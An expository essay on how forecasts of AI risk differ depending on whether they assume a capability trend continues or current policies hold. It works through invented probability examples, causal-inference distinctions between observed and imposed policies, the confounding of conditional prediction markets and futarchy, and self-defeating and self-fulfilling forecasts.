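# Trend-conditional and policy-conditional forecasts of AI risk

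## What a forecast of AI risk holds fixed

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some serious harm by some date. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish such estimates for harms that range from fraud to human extinction. Many estimates are conditional, meaning that the forecaster assumes something will stay as it is and works out what would follow. Some forecasters assume that a technical or economic trend will continue, while others assume that governments and companies will keep their current policies. Readers easily confuse the two assumptions because both sound like "if things go on as they are".

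An invented risk makes the difference plain. Suppose a forecaster worries that attackers will use AI to black out a large country for a week. The forecaster might publish any of these sentences:

- If AI capability keeps growing at its present rate, the chance of such a blackout before 2032 is 12%.
- If governments and companies adopt no new safeguards, the chance of such a blackout before 2032 is 15%.
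- The chance of such a blackout before 2032 is 9%.

One forecaster can hold all three estimates at once, so the different figures don't by themselves show that experts disagree. The 12% is the risk if capability keeps its pace, with whatever safeguards people adopt. The 15% is the risk if nobody adds safeguards, whether capability races ahead or stalls. The 9% is the overall risk across everything the forecaster thinks might happen. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that nobody adds safeguards, and thinks new safeguards would cut the risk to 5%. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%. Suppose the same forecaster also gives a 70% chance that capability keeps its pace, and puts the risk at 2% if it does not. The overall risk is again 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 2% = 9%.

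A *trend-conditional forecast* assumes that a measured trend, such as growth in AI capability or computing power, continues. A *policy-conditional forecast* assumes that a stated set of policies, present or proposed, is in force. An *all-things-considered forecast* makes no such assumption and averages over everything the forecaster thinks might happen, including changes of policy. "Trend-conditional" and "policy-conditional" are descriptive labels, not established terms, and few published forecasts use either.

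Events can make the condition of one forecast false while the condition of the other still holds. If a parliament orders grid operators to take their control systems off the internet while AI capability grows as before, the 15% forecast no longer applies because its condition has failed. The 12% forecast still applies, though the forecaster may want to revise it. If engineers instead hit a technical obstacle and capability stalls while legislators do nothing, the 15% forecast still applies but the 12% forecast does not. The 9% forecast applies in both cases.

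Some studies collect all these kinds of estimate together. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. With no condition, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. On the condition that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the expert median rose to 1.25%. With two safeguards added to that condition (protections against tricking the models into giving dangerous answers, and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders), it fell to 0.4%.

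The capability condition there fixes the level AI has reached rather than its rate of growth, so the forecast is related to trend-conditional forecasts but is not a pure example. It also shows how quickly a condition can be met. The experts gave a similar figure, 1.5%, on the condition that AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but later testing with the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already did it. Anyone who still quoted the 0.3% after that was quoting an average over futures in which the capability mostly arrived late.

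### Why the two conditions overlap

A trend in AI capability reflects what people have been paying for, building and allowing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contains a nearly pure example of a trend-conditional forecast. The forecasters assume that "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to coding work, will keep doubling at a constant rate, and they calculate when it will reach the twentyfold level that they associate with automated coding. Their condition doesn't mention laws, budgets or chip factories, although the doubling time depends on all of them.

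Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much one of them, spending on computing power, might matter. They started from a measure that the evaluation group METR uses, the "time horizon": the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model the horizon depends on the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms in turn improve at a pace that depends on the computing power available for experiments. If training and experiments each take a steady share of a developer's research computing, the model reduces to one line:

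growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research computing

Here *c* is a constant, which the three researchers estimated from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If the growth of computing halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too. The researchers then replaced the historical trend in computing with OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. With this change, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the historical trend.

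The evidence for the model is only suggestive. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. A single slope relating computing power to time horizon fitted the 30 data points well, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not call the result decisive. The model also assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems can do the research and improve algorithms without more chips, a slowdown in spending would slow the trend less than these dates imply.

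Still, the direction of the argument holds for anything the trend depends on. The slowdown in this example comes from a company's budget, but a government could also cause one by taxing the spending, restricting chip exports, or refusing permits for data centres and the power lines that serve them. So a forecaster who writes "if the trend continues" has already made an assumption about policy, that nobody with the power to cut off money, chips or permits will use it. The same trends can also lead to quite different politics. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives one scenario both a "race" and a "slowdown" ending.

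The overlap is only partial, because a trend can change while policy stays the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves fit four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Epoch AI discusses only technical causes: more computing power used when answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the written reasoning itself. The three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to all of AI. But assuming in early 2024 that no laws would change would not have helped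 a forecaster predict it.

The condition "if the trend continues" is incomplete until the forecaster says which trend. METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the group's 2026 update, put the more recent pace at tenfold a year. Over three years, the older pace multiplies the time horizon by about 35 and the newer one by a thousand. Two people can both "extrapolate the METR trend" and produce forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly thirty, even if they agree about politics.

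### Four meanings of "present policies"

Policy conditions are also vague. "Present policies" can mean at least four things, and a forecaster who does not specify which one leaves the reader to decide.

A *no-policy baseline* is a projection that assumes no policy aimed at the problem. For AI and biological weapons, that would be a world in which developers release models that answer any question about pathogens, and sellers of synthetic DNA ship to anyone who pays. The baseline is useful for measuring how much existing safeguards achieve, though it doesn't describe the actual world. The 1.25% in the biosecurity study is not a no-policy figure, because the condition behind it adds a capability and removes no safeguard.

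More often people mean the laws in force. A *current-policy baseline* assumes that policies already in force stay as they are and that nobody adds to them. In the United States it would include the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. A forecaster can hold the text of a law fixed and still not know how strict it will be. California passed its law, SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a year later the state still had to settle which companies such rules should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Legislators also designed SB 53 to produce evidence for later laws, so a forecast that assumes no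 later laws also assumes that SB 53 fails at one of its main purposes.

A wider reading counts announced intentions as well as laws. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies said they would move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. No law requires them to meet the new date. A forecaster who counts the promise will predict less data theft in 2028 than one who counts only laws. Part of the response is already in effect. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that the companies are restricting access to the cryptographic research.

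The loosest meaning is a standing habit of responding to visible danger. The cryptography episode is also an example of this, if one looks at the sequence of events rather than the resulting plan. Researchers found a danger and told the government, the government called for a faster change of standards, and the companies brought their schedules forward. A forecaster in 2025 who counted only laws and announced plans would have missed the new date, while one who expected people to react to trouble would have allowed for something like it. A forecast's *response assumption* is what the forecaster supposes people will do as a danger becomes visible.

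It is hard to decide how much of a response to assume, and the record outside AI is mixed. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, notes that action on climate change has pushed emissions below what business as usual would have produced. Ord had also expected a clear and present danger to unite people. The Covid pandemic did so for a few months, before opinion split along the usual national and political lines. Biosecurity specialists had expected governments to overspend on preparation for a while and then lose interest. Instead, spending on defence against future pandemics was weak in the United Kingdom and weaker in the United States from the start. So a forecaster cannot assume that people will respond adequately to AI's dangers once everyone can see them. But if "present policies" includes whatever people would probably do next, little of the original condition remains,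 and the forecast is in effect an all-things-considered one.

People use "business as usual" to mean a no-policy baseline, a current-policy baseline or the continuation of trends, an ambiguity that caused trouble in climate forecasting well before AI forecasters adopted the phrase. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the 272 experts they surveyed as a scenario in which organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" but add no further measures aimed at AI risk. This is a policy condition close to a current-policy baseline, but it also includes companies' voluntary practices. Even with this definition, experts had to decide how to treat a developer whose existing practice is to add safeguards with each new model, because the definition includes those safeguards as existing practice but excludes them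 as further measures.

The condition was then worded differently for the public. MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the study's authors works, described the same scenario as "adhering to current trajectories without additional intervention". Because a trajectory is a trend, a reader could reasonably think that the experts had assumed steady growth in AI capability. The definition the experts used does not mention capability, so each was free to imagine growth at any speed.

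### What the choice of condition could change

There are reasons to suspect that trend-conditional and policy-conditional forecasts differ in more than bookkeeping, and that a careful footnote would not settle the difference. Testing this requires evidence on three questions.

The wording of a forecast's condition can affect whom people hold accountable. "If capability keeps growing" leaves out the people who drive the growth, while "if governments and companies adopt no new safeguards" identifies specific actors, though they may not be the right ones to hold accountable. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into the capability to address a risk, the obligation to do so, and causal influence over the harm, which may belong to different people. For example, an investor who pays for the next data centre has causal influence over the trend but is not mentioned in a sentence about missing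 safeguards.

The choice of condition may affect which interventions people recommend. They may respond to a warning about a trend with a plan to slow it, and to a warning about missing safeguards with a list of safeguards. A forecast with no condition may not suggest any particular intervention. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker who is given only a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how timelines and capabilities would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. It is not yet clear whether AI forecasters draw their recommendations from the conditions they chose or had the recommendations in mind beforehand.

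Someone who reads "if governments and companies adopt no new safeguards, the chance is 15%" may take it as a reason to demand safeguards. The same reader may also forget the "if" within a day and remember only the 15%. If new safeguards are then adopted and no catastrophe occurs, the reader may conclude that the forecaster raised a false alarm.

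## How the two conditions differ in probability and cause

The forecaster who worried about a blackout reached an overall risk of 9% by taking the risk with new safeguards and the risk without them, and weighting each by its chance. The same sum works for any list of policies. If H is the harm, then adding up over every policy that might be in force gives

P(H) = Σ P(H given policy) × P(policy)

The left side is the all-things-considered forecast. Each P(H given policy) is a policy-conditional forecast, and each P(policy) is a forecast about politics. Two people who agree on every technical question can therefore publish different overall risk estimates if one expects a treaty and the other doesn't.

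A forecaster could instead sum over trends, and the arithmetic would be equally valid. The difference matters when someone is choosing a policy, because a policy can change a trend, and a forecast that assumes the trend continues leaves out that part of the policy's effect.

### A policy that also slows the trend

A law that required a licence for the largest AI training runs could reduce harm in two ways. Developers would have to secure their models to get a licence, so a given level of capability would do less damage. Getting a licence would also take time and money, so capability would grow more slowly. The policy would therefore affect harm both directly and through its effect on the capability trend.

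These figures are invented:

- The law has a 40% chance of passing.
- The trend in capability continues with chance 0.9 without the law and 0.3 with it.
- The chance of harm is 30% if the trend continues without the law, 20% if it continues under the law, and 5% if the trend stops, law or no law.

The two policy-conditional forecasts and the overall risk follow directly:

- Without the law: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%
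- With the law: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%
- Overall: 0.6 × 27.5% + 0.4 × 9.5% = 20.3%

The trend continues without the law in 54% of futures (0.6 × 0.9) and with the law in another 12% (0.4 × 0.3), for a total of 66%. The trend-conditional forecast is the average risk across that 66%, which is (0.54 × 30% + 0.12 × 20%) / 0.66 = 28.2%.

The risk is 28.2% if the trend continues and 27.5% if the law fails. These figures are so close that a journalist could swap the two conditions without noticing. But the choice of condition matters a great deal to a legislator who wants to know how much the law would help. Someone who keeps assuming that the trend continues will compare 30% with 20% and conclude that the law reduces the risk by 10 percentage points. The law's full effect is a reduction of 18 points, from 27.5% to 9.5%.

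If the law never causes the trend to continue when it would otherwise have stopped, then the trend continues despite the law in 30% of futures, and there the law lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. In another 10%, the trend would have stopped anyway, and the law doesn't change the risk. In the remaining 60%, the law stops the trend and lowers the risk from 30% to 5%. The average reduction is therefore 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 18 points. Of these, 15 come from futures in which the law stops the trend, which the condition "if the trend continues" excludes.

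In the terms of Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the 18 points are a total effect, which is the change in the outcome when someone sets the cause and lets everything downstream respond. The 10 points are a "controlled direct effect", which is the effect of the cause while someone holds an intermediate variable at a chosen level. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A health service that wants to know how well the drug works, given how people actually use aspirin, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether patients should take aspirin during the treatment needs the drug's direct effect at each dose of aspirin.

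The 10-point figure therefore applies only if the licensing law would not change the pace of AI development. It would suit a small country whose law could not alter the pace elsewhere, or a government that had already fixed the pace by other means, such as a cap on computing power. Such a cap, however, might hold the trend at a level where the law adds little.

Pearl also defines a "natural" direct effect, which suits a different policy choice. A drug company that could remove the headaches would want to know how well the drug worked without them, while patients kept taking aspirin for other complaints. The equivalent law would require security but leave the pace of development alone, which is roughly what a developer might lobby for. The trend would then continue with probability 0.9, as it would without any law, and the risk would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%. This law would reduce the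 risk by 9 percentage points, half as much as the licensing law. A trend-conditional forecast cannot distinguish the two laws, because the risk is the same under both if the trend continues.

Holding the trend fixed can understate or overstate what a policy achieves, so readers can't treat the figure as a lower limit. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows this for epidemiology, where researchers often hold an intermediate variable fixed by habit. The paper simulates the effect of women's education on breast cancer, with education lowering the risk by discouraging smoking but raising it by other routes. With smoking held fixed, better-educated women appeared to have a risk 13 points higher. When smoking could vary, the difference was 2 points. Holding an intermediate variable fixed shrinks the apparent effect when both routes push the same way, but can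 inflate it or reverse its sign when they push in opposite directions.

An AI policy could easily affect risk in opposing ways. Suppose the government sets up a public testing scheme instead of a licensing law, and good test results reassure investors, so that the trend continues with probability 0.9 under the scheme and only 0.5 without it. The three figures for harm stay the same. If the trend continues, the scheme lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, as the licensing law did. Yet the full risk is 18.5% with the scheme and 17.5% without it. A legislator who looked only at the trend-conditional comparison would therefore vote for a scheme that slightly raises the full risk.

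### Seeing a policy and imposing one

The figures in the licensing example assume that whatever makes the law more likely has no separate influence on harm, but legislators often act because they are frightened. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in online communities, which may adopt stricter rules because abuse is already rising. Someone comparing strict communities with lax ones could then find more abuse under the strict rules and blame the rules for it.

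A second invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose there is an even chance that serious danger from AI becomes visible in the next few years, perhaps through a bad accident. If it does, a government passes an emergency law with chance 0.8. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2. Where danger is visible, the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the law and 30% with it. Where danger is not visible, the risk is 10% without the law and 5% with it. So the law cuts the risk by two-fifths in the dangerous case and by half in the calm one. Out of 1,000 such futures, one would expect the following:

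| | Futures with the law | Catastrophes | Futures without the law | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger visible | 400 | 120 | 100 | 50 |
| Danger not visible | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| All futures | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

In the bottom row, catastrophe follows in 25% of the futures with the law and 18% of those without it, even though the law lowers the risk in both rows above. The law appears to raise the risk because it passes mostly in futures that were already dangerous.

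If someone could impose or block the law whether or not the danger was visible, visible danger would be equally common with and without the law. The risk would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% with the law imposed and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% with it blocked. The law therefore lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points, even though the observed risk is 7 points higher with the law than without it.

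Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes these as two separate quantities. P(H given policy) is the chance of harm once we learn that the policy is in force. P(H given do(policy)) is the chance of harm if we step in and put it in force, and this is the *interventional probability*. The formulas differ in one term:

P(H given policy) = Σ P(H given policy, danger) × P(danger given policy)

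P(H given do(policy)) = Σ P(H given policy, danger) × P(danger)

Both formulas sum over two cases, one where danger is visible and one where it is not. In the first formula, the weights on these cases are 0.8 and 0.2 when the law has passed, because its passing is evidence that danger is visible. In the second, the weights stay at 0.5 and 0.5, because someone imposes the law whether or not danger is visible, so the law is not evidence of either case.

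A policy-conditional forecast is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which quantity it gives. The same forecaster could correctly complete "if governments adopt no new safeguards, the chance is..." with either 18% or 30%. The 18% is the chance in futures where governments turn out to have done nothing, often because nothing alarming happened. The 30% is the chance if someone stopped them from acting, whether or not anything alarming happened. A campaigner for the law needs the 30%, as does a survey researcher who asks experts for the risk under two policies and subtracts one answer from the other.

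Weighting the observed figures by the probability of each policy gives the correct overall risk, 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 18% = 21.5%. Doing the same with the interventional figures gives 0.5 × 17.5% + 0.5 × 30% = 23.75%, which would be the overall risk if the government decided on the law by tossing a coin. The real figure is lower because the government tends to pass the law where it does most good. So readers can't recover the overall risk from two interventional estimates and the probability of the law.

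Calculating the interventional figures from the observed ones looks easy here because the example supplies the hidden variable. An actual forecaster has to decide what makes both the policy and the harm more likely, and might miss something. Pearl points out that no data could confirm or refute the assumptions in a causal diagram as simple as this one, so the answer depends entirely on them. A catastrophe that has never happened is harder still to forecast, because there are no observed rates to adjust. The forecast then depends on the forecaster's causal story alone, and readers can judge that story only if the forecaster writes it down.

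Simulation partly avoids this problem. Goyal and colleagues note that a researcher can run a simulated community twice from the same starting point, once with a rule and once without it, which nobody can do with a real community. Because the researcher chooses when to impose the rule, its presence isn't evidence of how bad things already were. The comparison therefore shows the rule's causal effect inside the simulator. Whether that effect holds outside depends on how well the simulated people resemble real ones, and *From Plausible to Causal* stresses that believable behaviour doesn't establish this. Similarly, a vivid scenario of AI catastrophe may show a plausible path from a missing law to a disaster without showing that the law would have blocked that path.

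The same paper helps with the problem of false alarms by measuring how likely it is that the emergency law prevented a catastrophe, given that the government imposed it and no catastrophe followed. If the law never causes a catastrophe, this probability is the 12.5 percentage points by which it lowers the risk divided by the 82.5% chance of no catastrophe under the law, or about 15%. In the other 85% of futures without a catastrophe under the law, none would have happened anyway. A critic who said after a quiet decade that the law had made no difference would probably be right, even though the law was well worth having, so a single quiet outcome is poor evidence about whether the warning was sound.

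### Conditional markets as policy guides

Forecasters have tried to get policy-conditional figures from markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents suggests a probability of about 25%. In a conditional market, all traders also get their money back if the condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that governments could use such markets to compare policies. In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, Hanson gave the example of moving troops. Traders would bet on the chance of war if the troops move in one market and if they stay in another, and an official would compare the prices. Hanson calls a system of government that follows such prices "futarchy".

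The objection is that these prices are estimates of the observed kind. Traders lose money unless they consider what else would be true in a world where the condition holds. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early version of the argument posted online in 2015, describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In the example, whether Kim Jong-Un still ruled North Korea influenced both the election and the chance of an attack. The price would then link Clinton to an attack even if her election did nothing to cause it.

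In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a market on nuclear war, conditional on Donald Trump enforcing a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would rightly consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other. They would also reason that a president who had just declared a no-fly zone was in a belligerent mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would combine both considerations, so nobody could tell from it the effect of the no-fly zone alone.

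In the emergency law example, traders who knew every figure would price AI catastrophe at 25 cents with the law and 18 cents without it. An official who compared those prices would conclude that the law causes deaths, even if every trader knew that it saves lives.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the bias exists and says it arises when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone uses that information to make the decision. If the price already reflects everything the decision-maker knows, the decision reveals nothing new and the bias disappears. Hanson therefore recommends letting insiders trade and announcing the time of the decision just before it is made. *Decision Selection Bias* considers a board deciding whether to keep a chief executive. Traders know only a range of possible share prices with and without the executive, while the board knows the exact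 values. In the worst case, market prices favour keeping an executive whom the board should dismiss based on the traders' own information. Hanson had to choose the numbers to get this result, and found that such reversals were rare across a range of other correlations.

Dynomight uses two coins to argue that letting the market itself make the decision doesn't remove the bias. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and traders give a 59% chance that it is the all-heads coin. At the close of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract for heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin. Coin A is more likely to land heads given what anyone knows at the start, but a trader should pay more for coin B because the refund removes most of the bad outcomes from its price. If someone discovers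 that B always lands heads, the trader wins, and if someone discovers that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey later ran this as a real experiment, and traders bid coin B far above coin A. The organisers revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed, and prices were accurate again by the close. Dynomight responded with a version in which the market might close on any day, before or after the truth came out, so the bias could last to the end. Hanson agreed that prices would be badly wrong in both versions, and proposed holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins. That seems a reasonable solution for an organisation that can schedule its own decisions. It seems less practical for a legislature in the middle of an AI emergency, when information arrives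 hourly.

A reader who commented on Dynomight's essay offered a partial defence, accepting the bias but arguing that it mainly affects options the market is unlikely to choose. In a market on cancer treatments, for example, one option might be to cut off the patient's left leg, with a 1% chance that scans will show this to be the best treatment. Traders can bid up its price at little risk, since they expect a refund unless the scans favour amputation. But once the price is high enough that the surgeon might operate, anyone who thinks amputation is a bad idea should sell. On this view, the top-ranked option may still be the right one even though the prices are wrong. This defence is of limited help for AI risk, because people quote forecasts of catastrophe as numbers, and the policies they most want to know about often have little chance of adoption.

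*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and denies that letting the market decide helps even with the ranking. Its main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would cost half a billion dollars and slightly harm national welfare. Traders may take approval as a sign that the economy is strong enough to afford the waste. Contracts on prosperity given the statue then trade high, and the market approves it. The same bias can make the market reject a useful policy, such as a bailout before a possible economic crisis. Approval would show that traders collectively expect a crisis, so a contract on prosperity given a bailout trades low even if the bailout would help. The bias is worst when individual traders know little, because they then learn the most from the market's decision. An emergency halt to AI development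 would fit this description closely, because traders' private estimates of the danger vary enormously and the market's approval of a halt would be evidence that the danger was real.

There is little evidence of how often this happens. The essay cites conditional markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s, in which employees bet on how customers would rate possible car features if Ford tested them. Features with low and middling prices did worse than the prices implied. Perhaps employees reasoned that any feature management chose to test must have some merit, which would be an example of the selection effect. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those bets, which alone would explain the result. Incentives are also a problem in some decision markets. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a result by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that a fully informed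 trader with no stake in the decision can profit in such markets by steering it to the worse option.

Randomisation is the standard way to remove this sort of bias in medicine, and in principle it works here too. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes that a decision-maker cancel 99.9% of markets and refund the bets. In the remaining 0.1%, the decision-maker picks an option at random, and only those bets count. Since a random choice carries no information about the state of the world, traders should bet on the policy's effect alone, and the decision-maker can use their prices in the other 99.9% of cases.

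Most of the objections are about money. Few traders will research a question that has a one in a thousand chance of paying, so the organiser has to offer about a thousand times the usual subsidy. According to the essay, insurance would make this affordable: a 0.1% chance of paying out $10 million should cost little more than $10,000. Manipulation is a more serious worry. *Futarchy is parasitic* describes a contractor that bids up the market on its own proposal. If 1% of markets settle at random and officials otherwise follow the highest price 80% of the time, the contractor could stake roughly 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to break even. Hanson suggests a milder scheme that randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals a market has approved. This would improve the estimates for rejection but might leave the estimates for adoption biased.

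Randomisation only works for people who agree to it. A reader of the proposal raised this objection, which is probably the decisive one for AI policy. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't commit Apple to suing at random, and a forecaster can't commit Congress or the Chinese government to deciding the licensing of AI models by lottery, even one time in a thousand. Conditional markets on such laws can still be useful, and Dynomight wants more of them, as long as people read them as they would observational statistics. If traders put the chance of catastrophe at 25% with a law and 18% without it, that is a reason to ask what they think would cause the law to pass.

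### The asteroid and the response assumption

Even a forecaster who avoids all these errors has to decide how much human effort to include in the forecast. Asteroids are a simple example because nobody causes them. Suppose astronomers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a city-destroying asteroid is on course to hit a populated area this century. Suppose also that space agencies would deflect nine out of ten such asteroids if they keep watching and keep their deflection craft ready. The chance that an asteroid destroys a city is then 1 in 10,000.

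A finance minister who sees only the 1 in 10,000 may decide that the risk is too small to pay for, and cancel the programme. The risk at once becomes 1 in 1,000. Neither figure was wrong. The smaller one included a response that the minister then took as unnecessary, and the larger one is the risk if nobody attempts a deflection. The case for the programme rests on the difference between them, and the better the agencies are at their job, the more their work makes the overall figure look like an argument for closing them down. (The example needs an asteroid of moderate size. According to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, none of the known methods of deflection would work on one large enough to cause human extinction.)

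The probability that an asteroid hits Earth if no one tries to stop it has a clear meaning, because the asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on human activity. AI development does, so a forecast that removes all human activity has no AI and no risk. Forecasters tend to imagine instead that capabilities keep growing while safety work makes no progress, but much safety work is also product development. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and it is unclear whether a no-policy baseline should include that training. Commercial motives don't address every risk, however. A chatbot that insults customers costs its developer money immediately, whereas a small chance of a disaster that would affect everyone may not show up in the developer's accounts.

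It is more sensible to estimate the effect of specific policies than to imagine a world without any caution. Biosecurity experts, for example, estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without two named safeguards. Their estimates are still judgements, and the distinction between observing a policy and imposing it still applies. An expert who pictured the sort of world that would adopt both safeguards, with a more careful government and better-run laboratories, would have attributed some of the effect of that care to the safeguards.

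Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI this century already assumes some response to that risk. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord builds it from a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future. The 20% reflects both the difficulty of the problem and the effort Ord expects people to put into solving it, so a funder can't work out from these figures what the risk would be with twice or half as much safety work.

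## Forecasts that change what they predict, and how to check them

Ord's 10% estimate allows for the effort people will put into reducing the risk, but estimates like his may influence how much effort they make. A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the chance of what it predicts. A warning about AI might frighten a government into passing a law that prevents the harm. It might also start a race to build dangerous systems by persuading rival governments that one has begun.

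### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their savings. In another of his examples, which is closer to AI politics, two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's moves with precautions of its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause one. Anyone who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right from the start. Merton gave the opposite case only a footnote, calling it the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction fails because people change their behaviour in response to it. The person who made the prediction may have been right about the danger but still look foolish.

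Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. Let *p* be the published probability and R(*p*) the probability that results once people have read it. The forecast stays correct after publication if

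R(*p*) = *p*

The three economists showed that at least one such *p* exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits, as a probability does, and R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph of outcome against forecast, R is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The square's rising diagonal contains every point where outcome and forecast are equal. R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

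Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough caution to remove half a point of risk. Publishing a forecast of 30% would lower the risk to 15%, making the forecast too high, while publishing 20% would lower the risk to 20%, making the forecast correct.

However, governments often respond in jumps. Suppose a parliament passes a safety law if the published risk is at least 15% and otherwise does nothing, and the law cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. Any forecast of 15% or more makes the risk 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no published forecast can be correct.

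A forecaster may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know in full how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

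Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for hope in some situations. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. But people in the model correct their expectations after each mistake, and they may not get the chance to do so after a catastrophe.

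When people react to a forecast, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose two governments will hold back if the published chance of an AI arms race is below 50%, and rush ahead otherwise. A race is 20% likely if they hold back and 90% likely if they rush ahead. A forecaster could publish either 20% or 90% and be right, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish.

### What a condition repairs

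*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) treats a forecast as a cause of the outcome it predicts. It defines a forecast F of an outcome Y as correct if F = P(Y given do(F)), meaning that F matches the probabilities that result from publishing it. In its simplified Covid example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. Infections are then low if the forecast is above one half and high otherwise, so every forecast is wrong.

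A conditional forecast avoids this problem. The forecaster predicts many infections without distancing and few with it, and both predictions stay true whatever policymakers do after reading them.

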